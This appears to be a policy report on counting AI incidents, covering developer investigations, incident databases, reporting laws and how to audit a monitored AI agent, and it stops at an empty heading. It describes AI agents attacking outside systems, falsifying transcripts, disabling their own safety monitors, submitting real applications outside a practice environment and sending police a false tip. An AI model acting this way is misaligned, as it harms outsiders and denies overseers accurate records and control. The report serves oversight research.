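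Repeated simulations give a better idea of how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic put its models in an imitation of the faulty test, where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the newer models acted harmfully, they had first correctly stated that the situation was fake. Anthropic also doesn't know how often agents meet such impossible tasks in real use, so nobody can turn the 33% into an expected number of incidents.

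### METR's investigations

METR has published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which noze summarises in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Investigators spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. According to the summary, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, or falsified. Searches like Anthropic's depend on transcripts, so even a perfect reviewer could miss an incident if the transcript did not show what the agent had done.

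Anthropic has given METR wide access to examine Anthropic's own four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident, partly because it expected outside scrutiny.

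An outside review based only on a company's documents is much weaker because it covers only what the company already knows. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of the report and other materials. An early version of the model had broken into an outside system in January, but nobody at Anthropic knew, so the company could not have told the reviewers. The incident was not sabotage in the report's sense, and knowing about it might not have changed METR's conclusions.

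METR's later publications on Anthropic address other questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this study as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. As of early November, the detailed public account of the four incidents still came from Anthropic.

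METR's independence has limits too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR needs their cooperation to see anything non-public. Even so, in a November study hosted by Anthropic, METR compared the company's public risk report with the private version and other internal data, and said openly that the public one understated how much the company's progress had accelerated.

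## Public AI incident databases and the new reporting laws

Outsiders cannot search a developer's transcripts, so they learn how often AI systems cause harm from company disclosures and from public databases, which draw mostly on the news. New laws require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but the public will see little of this information.

### How incidents enter the databases

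Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping to give AI companies a shared record of failures like aviation's. Anyone can submit an alleged incident, and editors decide which submissions to publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that run the systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI incident monitor in 2023. The monitor crawls the web for news stories about AI incidents and groups those about the same event. It also includes hazards, which could have led to harm but did not.

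The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how they are collected and counted. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with a third, removed hazards and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two thirds of them (6,129) came from the OECD monitor, which crawls news articles.

According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), news coverage favours incidents that are novel or emotive, involve a human story, or cause serious and measurable harm such as a death. A chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide is likely to reach the databases, but a coding agent that deletes a small company's files usually won't unless the owner complains publicly and a journalist takes an interest.

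Capture–recapture would not correct for this, because both databases favour the same newsworthy incidents and the estimated total would be too low.

### Catalogues of agent incidents

Researchers have built more specialised collections for AI agents. The Agent Incident Registry is the largest discussed here that gives a source for every entry, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. They are unusually direct about the limits of the result: "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". Their employer sells security products for agents, so it could have benefited from a more alarming interpretation.

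The warning is needed because the share of harmful records depends mainly on how many demonstrations researchers happen to publish. Of the 487 records, 285 are responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 202 are attacks and failures seen in use, and 179 of those involved harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of them harmful. Without that website, the share would be 31%, even though the agents would have behaved the same way.

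The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which have the least independence, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 92% of the assistant records were vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 44% for autonomous agents, so we can't conclude from this gap that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of records, the harm rates were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents.

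METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and covers cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. By June 2026 it had 44 cases. METR took 18 from its own tests and 21 from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other two anonymously. The database listed far more cases for Anthropic than for OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic had published more.

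None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is true of these incidents but is weak evidence about others, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

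### What companies tell investors

American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission have to disclose material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents from the public databases with these filings. For 1,901 incidents, they had the company's filings from both before and after the event.

In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk in either filing. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This test is lenient because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counts as covering any incident of that kind. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

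AI models did most of the classification, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. Even when a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% of the incidents had no match.

The comparison shows that filings are a poor substitute for the databases. It doesn't show how complete the databases are, because every incident it covers came from them. To estimate their completeness, researchers would have to start with incidents that companies had disclosed and check how many were in the databases. Companies have disclosed so few incidents that the estimate would be very uncertain.

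### An example of the missing exposure figure

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched the social network X, rather than news reports, for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the system's users or developers, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 transcripts. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

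They suggest that the increase may reflect a change in how the systems behave or greater use of agents, but that people may also have become more likely to post good evidence. In the notation of the first section, the change in the count is the product of the changes in the true rate *r*, the capture probability *p* and the exposure *T*:

4.9 = change in *r* × change in *p* × change in *T*.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agent sessions took place in those months. The table shows how the true rate would have changed under different assumptions.

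| Growth in agent use | True rate if people were as likely to post as before | True rate if they were 1.7 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times as high | 2.9 times as high |
| Doubled | 2.5 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| Tripled | 1.6 times as high | About the same |
| Five times | About the same | About 40% lower |

The 1.7 is only a stand-in, since an increase in scheming could have caused the increase in posts about it. The first column matters more. A session count from each of the main developers would let a reader choose the right row, but without those counts, the 698 incidents are consistent both with agents that became much worse and with agents that improved.

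The study is better evidence that certain behaviour occurs outside laboratories. In one case, a coding agent deleted a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. But users can post only what they notice, so the attempts at concealment in the collection will mostly be ones that failed.

### What the new laws require

Reporting laws could provide data that volunteers cannot collect, because the laws apply to the companies that hold it. The table compares the main rules as they stood in autumn 2026.

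| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Must exposure be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other authorities | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; exempt from public records law | No, but the office may add requirements |
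| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; without undue delay for models | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Not in the Act's reporting articles |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials, who were still designing the process in October | Not settled |
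| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers that train and test advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary, so none is binding | Three federal agencies | Not among the contents Hoefer lists |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

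1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
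4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered serious harm. A developer's report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither state's form requires the number of sessions, users or test runs in which such an incident could have occurred.

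New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law).

The EU's definition is broader. Article 3 of the AI Act includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, not the public.

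The federal steps came soon after Anthropic disclosed its less severe cases in October. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents. Days later, the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. The definition applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected, but not if an attacker directed the agent. The guidance also covers near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

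### Incidents nobody has looked for

Most of these rules govern the disclosure step of the reporting chain, but an incident has to be detected, attributed and recorded before a deadline can matter. Anthropic learned of its January break-in at least six months afterwards. If that incident had qualified under New York's law, and the law had been in force, the 72-hour reporting period would have begun in August or early September.

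The start of New York's reporting period is slightly harder to delay than California's. In the version published by the New York State Senate, the period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. But the period doesn't start while the only evidence of an incident is in a transcript that nobody has read.

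Such deadlines can even discourage developers from looking for incidents, because a developer that doesn't look has nothing to report. SB 53 offsets this a little by requiring large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the search, so a developer could comply with a framework that promised very little.

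The federal guidance focuses more on the earlier steps. It recommends that developers keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve evidence and reconstruct what agents did, which should improve recording and attribution. However, developers don't have to follow it.

The last two steps of the chain also fail for anyone who relies on public databases. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed. If the first report contains no incidents, readers won't be able to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the incident rate, because they won't know the exposure or how thoroughly developers searched for incidents.

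### Which of the 2026 incidents would count

The next table applies the definitions to incidents from the previous section. Its classifications are interpretations of the wording, not rulings by a court or regulator.

| Incident | California and New York | Federal definition of a control incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not, unless the deception category applies | Probably |
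| Claude models enter outside organisations' systems during tests | Probably not | Arguable |
| A Claude model submits real visa applications instead of practice ones | No | Probably |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false murder tip | No | Doubtful |

None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category in the state laws could apply. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate, because METR found that some of the transcripts it examined were falsified. The category could apply if agents falsified them to mislead OpenAI's monitoring and the deception also demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

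The federal definition fits more of the cases because it doesn't require harm. Hoefer considers the visa applications a good example, since the model was supposed to stay in a practice environment. It is debatable whether the agents in the Claude break-ins compromised a control, because they had instructions to attack and reached real systems through a connection that humans had left open by mistake. The false tip fits even less well, because the model's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A definition based on broken limits can miss harm that occurs because nobody set a limit. The White House demand does not require a broken limit and would presumably cover all four cases.

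The EU code of practice may come closest among the formal regimes to covering the break-ins, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

Narrow thresholds also leave out harm that is spread across many separate incidents. The first section described an estimate that 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm went badly in 2025. California's catastrophic threshold applies to a single incident, so those conversations would not meet it, however many people they harmed in total. A developer could comply fully with the law without reporting any of them.

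### The case for confidential reports

A good incident report describes what failed, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards were inadequate, and plaintiffs and prosecutors would want the same information. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) thinks this is the main reason companies have not contributed to shared databases as he had hoped. He points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies collect complaints and bug reports but avoid describing them as harm.

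Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. This supports having separate channels for the two purposes, as in aviation, where NASA keeps reports apart from the FAA's enforcement.

Security is another reason to restrict access, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape. McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and political support. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and begin with voluntary reporting.

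Reporting laws also burden companies. California's legislature limited SB 53 to the largest models partly to spare smaller developers, though it acknowledged that their models might need rules later.

### The case for wider and more public reporting

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the computing power used in training is a poor guide to which systems need monitoring. They prefer to consider how much autonomy a system has, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what happens. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm powered by such models. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, including those that build and deploy agents.

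Experience in aviation supports collecting reports from several groups. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. AI incidents will probably be harder to capture, because a bird strike is much easier to notice than an agent's unauthorised access to a server. Two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed, so they could not have reported the incidents through a form for victims.

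California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its emergency office must review only the reports from developers; reviewing those from the public is optional. The form also includes a question about why the event qualifies as critical, which ordinary users will often be unable to answer.

Publicity can itself improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. When reports are confidential, the authority that receives them can act on them, but customers and investors can't.

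*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The arguments for confidentiality mostly concern a report's narrative, including who knew what. They are much weaker for figures on how many sessions an agent ran or how many transcripts its developer searched. Those figures would reveal little to an attacker or a plaintiff, although companies may consider usage figures commercially sensitive. New York might not need another law to obtain them, because its new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would serve safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*).

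## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases, including the step of the reporting chain that failed in each.

| Case | What counts as an incident | Is exposure known? | Who records | Step that failed | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Harm from medical care | Yes, in admissions | Staff | Detection and recording | Reviews of patients' files |
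| Air traffic control | Aircraft closer together than the minimum distance | Yes, in flights | Controllers and managers | Recording, and attribution at Dallas–Fort Worth | Whistleblowers, radar data and a collision |
| Nuclear power | Core damage or a precursor to it | Yes, in reactor-years | Plant staff | Attribution | A nozzle that tipped during a repair |
| Driverless cars and driver assistance | A crash | For Waymo only | Companies, and police for human drivers | Recording (human drivers), detection (driver assistance) | Surveys of drivers and a federal investigation |
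| AI in clinical care | Harm or a malfunction linked to a device | No | Manufacturers and hospitals | Detection | Tests on hospitals' own patients |
| AI agents | Unauthorised action against outsiders | Partly, in test runs | The developer | Detection | An attack that the victim disclosed |
| Public AI incident databases | Harm linked to an AI system, with varying definitions | No | Volunteers and researchers, mostly from news | Disclosure and capture | Estimates from a developer's usage figures |

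In several of these cases, the evidence that exposed the gap already existed. Hospitals had their patients' files, the FAA had radar recordings and Anthropic had transcripts. Research on airlines and workplace injuries helps explain why organisations leave such evidence unused.

### Why measurement is missing

People can't count failures until they agree on what a failure is. Hospital staff regarded much of the harm they didn't report as a normal side effect, and the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Even detailed definitions may leave failures unrecorded. American employers have federal rules on which injuries to record, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* lists complex definitions among the causes of missing records, along with difficulty deciding whether an injury happened at work.

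Exposure data can be missing even in a field as well documented as aviation. When Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang wrote the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), nobody had published the number of jet flights between richer and poorer countries. They estimated it by counting a week's flights on every fifth page of a June 1992 airline guide and scaling the result up to ten years. They accepted this rough estimate because they considered its error small compared with the random variation in fatal accidents.

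The people who keep a record are also often the ones it is used to judge, like the managers at Dallas–Fort Worth. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between employer recordkeeping and underreporting*, interviewed the people who kept injury records at workplaces in Washington State and found that 90% did not follow the federal rules. Many of these failures may have been honest mistakes, and some mistakes add injuries to a log. But Wuellner and Phipps (2016), in *Identifying patterns in employer reporting errors*, note growing evidence that under-reporting varies with the workplace and the kind of injury. Two employers' logs may therefore have quite different capture probabilities.

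Recording a failure can also harm the worker or employer involved. Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues studied four health care facilities whose official injury logs covered only a third of the workers' compensation records. Of the injured workers they followed by survey, 45% had a compensation claim. If both figures apply to the same kinds of injury, and few logged injuries lacked a claim, only about 15% of injuries reached the logs. Some of the others may have been too minor to qualify. Workers worried about their income, reputation and career prospects, and doubted that they were eligible for compensation. Employers also have reasons to keep the count low. Safety News Alert's *Which companies under-report injuries* notes that injury rates affect competitive bidding for construction work.

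If fear of dismissal discourages reporting, recorded injuries should fall when jobs are scarce, but deaths should not. *Cyclical Fluctuations in Workplace Accidents* (Boone and van Ours, 2002) found this pattern in OECD countries. *The Effect of Macroeconomic Conditions on Occupational Health and Safety* (Economou and Theodossiou, 2011) instead found that in 13 EU countries, fatal and non-fatal accidents both fell when unemployment rose temporarily, and both were higher where unemployment stayed high. Economou and Theodossiou took this as evidence against under-reporting. However, they divided accidents by population instead of number of workers, so both rates fall when fewer people have jobs, even if risk and reporting stay the same. In one of their models, unemployment also had a much stronger effect on non-fatal accidents than on fatal ones, which is consistent with some under-reporting.

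A long quiet period can make measurement seem unnecessary. An airline that averages one fatal accident per decade has a 37% chance of having none in a given decade. American Airlines had no passenger deaths on domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, while USAir had the highest death risk of the large national airlines. Over the next three years, American had a fatal accident and USAir had none.

### Do more reports mean less safety?

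If incident counts measured safety, organisations with more minor incidents should also have more deaths. Several studies have compared the two, because deaths are much harder to leave out of a record.

Barnett and Wang made this comparison for major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They added up the proportion of passengers killed in each accident and divided the total by the number of flights, which gives the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. Airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower risk of death. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, recorded incidents and accidents per flight doubled while the risk of death fell by two thirds.

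The correlations are weak evidence that more reports mean greater safety. Barnett and Wang reported no significance test, and with ten airlines, for example, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 in either direction would be statistically significant. The death figures were also very noisy. USAir's risk went from about a fifth of the other national airlines' in one decade to about five times theirs in the next, 1987–1996. Barnett and Wang concluded that chance could explain the differences between these airlines, and if the airlines were equally safe, no measure could have predicted which would have more deaths.

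Studies of construction have also found an inverse relationship between deaths and non-fatal accidents. *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found a statistically significant one in Finland between 1977 and 1991, although fifteen years of national figures is a small sample. *States with low non-fatal injury rates have high fatality rates and vice-versa* (Mendeloff and Burns, 2013) found a similar pattern across American states. That study left out deaths from road crashes and violence, about 25–30% of construction deaths, to concentrate on the hazards of building work, according to the CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*.

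One explanation is that workers in some states report fewer of their injuries. States with few recorded injuries and many deaths tended to have lower compensation benefits and weaker unions, according to RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), so workers there may have had less to gain from reporting. Saloniemi and Oksanen instead favoured the explanation that minor and fatal accidents have different causes, though they cautioned that social factors influence which non-fatal accidents get recorded. If the problem is reporting, complete records could show that injuries and deaths rise together, but if the causes differ, even a complete record of minor injuries would be a poor guide to the risk of death.

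A much larger American analysis, *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), examined 17 years of data covering trillions of hours of work. It found no discernible association in either direction between deaths and the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. It also found that recordable injuries occurred almost entirely at random.

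ENR's *Matthew R. Hallowell* reports advice that companies should not quote their injury rate even to one decimal place unless it covers at least 300 million hours of work. At a rate of 1.0 injury per 200,000 hours, that much work would produce 1,500 injuries, enough to put the true rate between about 0.95 and 1.05. At the same rate, a company with 1,000 employees would expect about ten injuries a year, and a count of ten would be consistent with a true rate from 0.5 to 1.8.

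*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) measured missing injuries directly by comparing the official logs of 38 contractors on a large American construction site with medical claims to the site's insurance programme. The study also surveyed workers about safety climate, or how seriously they thought their employer took safety. Contractors with a poor climate left 81% of the injuries that belonged in their logs unrecorded, compared with 47% for those with a good climate. A contractor with a poor climate could therefore have up to 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still record no more of them. The study covers only one site, and some injured workers may not have made a claim. In a later survey of 1,238 employees in 33 organisations, supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted under-reporting more consistently than the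 overall safety climate did.

### Learning from reports and counting them

Some researchers reject using incident reports to measure safety. Macrae (2016) makes this argument about health care, and *Systematic review of types of safety incidents* cites him for the view that reporting is "a social process for learning". On this view, a report is meant to prompt an investigation, so it needs only enough detail to show that something deserves a closer look. If publicity about a hazard leads staff to report it more often, the count becomes useless as a statistic, but investigators have more reports to learn from.

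Collecting more reports doesn't ensure that anyone learns from them. England's national system had received more than 4 million reports since 2003, compared with about 1.25 million in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Yet *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* finds little evidence that care became safer. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, staff's most common complaint about report handling was that reports rarely led to concrete changes.

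*Motivations for Incident Reporting* makes a case for counting minor incidents because they are frequent enough for statistical analysis, while accidents are too rare. But a larger count leaves out incidents that people never report, and it doesn't show that minor incidents predict serious ones. Large collections of reports can still help find causes. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a published reply to Macrae, draws on an analysis of over 50,000 free-text reports from primary care and agrees with him that simply seeking more reports is not the answer.

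Selective reporting also limits learning. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots and found that the number of reports depended on the type of error. Reports of incidents caused by poor decisions offered especially little to learn from.

A count still has some use for measurement, because confirmed incidents set a minimum for the true number. Suppose the owner of the pharmacy agent in the first section claims that it supplies a wrong drug in no more than five of every million renewals. If a million renewals produce twelve confirmed cases, the claim is almost certainly false. At a true rate of five per million, and assuming the errors are independent, twelve or more cases would occur in only about one of every 180 batches of a million renewals. Any unreported cases would make the claim even less plausible.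 But a log with only two cases would not show that the claim was true, because other cases might have gone unreported.

A claim that the incident rate is low needs an estimate from a source that doesn't depend on people choosing to report, such as a record review or a search of radar data. Patient Safety Learning's *I'm going to Datix you* describes software at The Ottawa Hospital that creates an incident record when certain events occur, which a clinician then reviews. One possible trigger is a patient's return to the emergency department within three days. The method still misses harm that doesn't set off a trigger. Hospitals should count these records separately from staff reports, because otherwise the total will rise as soon as they switch the software on.

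### Differences that affect the choice of method

Counting incidents is practical only when failures are frequent enough. Even with perfect records, an observer comparing two periods of equal exposure needs about 46 incidents in the earlier one to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the rate has halved. Hospitals and car fleets can reach that number for common injuries, but nuclear regulators can't for core damage.

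Victims can provide an independent check only if they notice the harm. A driver hit by a robotaxi can file an insurance claim, but a patient whose sepsis a model missed usually doesn't know there is anything to report. When victims don't notice the harm, complaints are of little use as a second record, so someone has to examine the system's own data.

Investigators can search operating logs for failures that nobody noticed at the time, if the logs still exist. An agent's transcript is weaker evidence than a radar log because the agent writes part of the transcript itself, whereas an air traffic controller can't change the aircraft positions that radar records.

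The faster a system changes, the less time there is to measure it. A harm rate that takes years to produce can still describe American hospitals fairly well, because the rate there barely changed in a decade. AI developers replace their models much faster. By the time Anthropic discovered the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, it had been testing newer models for months.

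## What evidence a safety claim about a deployed AI system needs

Suppose the pharmacy agent from the first section handles 10 million sessions a year. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every session and flags suspicious ones, which pharmacists then check. Over the year, the pharmacists confirmed 40 incidents, or four per million sessions. The owner claims that the agent supplies a wrong drug or dose in at most five sessions per million, which seems consistent with that count. To check the claim, the owner has to decide what it covers, then measure how many incidents the monitor missed.

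### The version, the use and the harm

The claim should name one version of the system, specifying the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and the monitor, because a change to any of them can alter how many errors occur or how many are discovered. It should also describe the use, such as repeat prescriptions for adults, with a pharmacist who checks each package before handing it over.

Many of the agent's errors never reach a patient because the pharmacist catches them. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss as the probability that a system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the severity of the harm. The second probability depends on how much the system does without human checks. Their numbers are only illustrative, but separating failure from harm is useful. If pharmacists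 catch nine of every ten wrong packages, removing their check would multiply incidents by ten, even though the agent would make no more mistakes.

The definition of an incident also has to be fixed before counting starts, because an owner who switched definitions halfway through the year could lower the count without preventing any errors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definitions, under which a patient taking home the wrong package without coming to harm would be a hazard, not an incident. The pharmacy's claim concerns wrong drugs and doses, so here the same event counts as an incident, and only an error that the pharmacist stops at the counter is a near miss.

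### A complete log of sessions

The number of sessions should come from a source that the agent can't alter, such as billing records. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Sessions like these would be missing from the monitor's log, so auditors sampling from that log could never select them. If billing records show 10 million sessions and the monitor's log has 9.9 million, auditors should examine the other 100,000 first, because an agent that works without its monitor may also break other rules.

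Auditors need supporting records as well as a count of incidents. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using their agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools. For the pharmacy, the essential record is the doctor's original prescription. Without it, an auditor could confirm that the package matched the agent's order but not that the agent ordered the right drug.

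### Auditing the sessions that the monitor passed

Auditors now draw 20,000 sessions at random from those the monitor did not flag, compare each with the original prescription, and find one incident. The monitor flags so few sessions that the unflagged ones still number about 10 million. Each audited session therefore represents 500, and the estimate is

missed incidents = 1 × 10,000,000 / 20,000 = 500.

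Adding the 40 confirmed cases brings the total to 540 incidents. The capture probability is 40/540, or about 7%. The incident rate is 54 per million, eleven times what the owner claimed.

An estimate based on one incident is very uncertain. The next table shows what the owner could conclude from three possible results, with 95% ranges that allow for chance in the audit.

| Incidents found in 20,000 audits | Missed in the year | Capture probability | Total per million sessions |
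|---|---|---|---|
| None | Up to 1,500 | At least 3% | Up to 154 |
| One | 500 (13 to 2,800) | 7% (1% to 76%) | 54 (5 to 280) |
| Five | 2,500 (810 to 5,800) | 2% (0.7% to 5%) | 254 (85 to 590) |

The low end of the middle row is close to the claimed rate, so the audit doesn't completely rule out the claim. But the claim allows 50 incidents a year and pharmacists have already confirmed 40, so it can be true only if the monitor missed no more than ten. If the monitor had missed ten, an audit of this size would have had a 2% chance of finding one.

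A clean audit would not have rescued the claim either, because by the rule of three it would still allow 1,500 missed incidents. To show that the monitor missed fewer than 100, auditors would have to check

3 × 10,000,000 / 100 = 300,000 sessions

and find nothing. If they found a single incident, they would need about 474,000. Showing that it missed fewer than ten would take about 2.6 million clean audits, more than a quarter of all sessions. The owner would do better to improve the monitor or to make a weaker claim. After an audit that found one incident, "no more than 280 per million" is about the strongest claim that the evidence supports.

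### Auditors' errors, costs and privacy

These figures assume that auditors make no mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the incidents in their sample, the estimate rises from 500 to 625. False alarms can distort the estimate more when incidents are rare. An auditor who wrongly flags one correct session in 20,000 would, on average, report one incident in a sample from an agent that caused none. Several people should therefore check each finding independently before anyone multiplies the count by 500.

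Checking 300,000 sessions at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 pharmacists working full-time for a year. AI reviewers would cost less, but their errors also need measuring. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

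Continuous monitoring requires additional computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

Privacy also limits an audit. Auditors do not need a patient's name, but removing the patient's age, weight and other medicines could hide the error they are looking for. If patients can refuse to let auditors read their sessions, the sample represents only those who agreed. The owner should publish the share who refused and limit the safety claim to patients who agreed.

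### Planting test incidents

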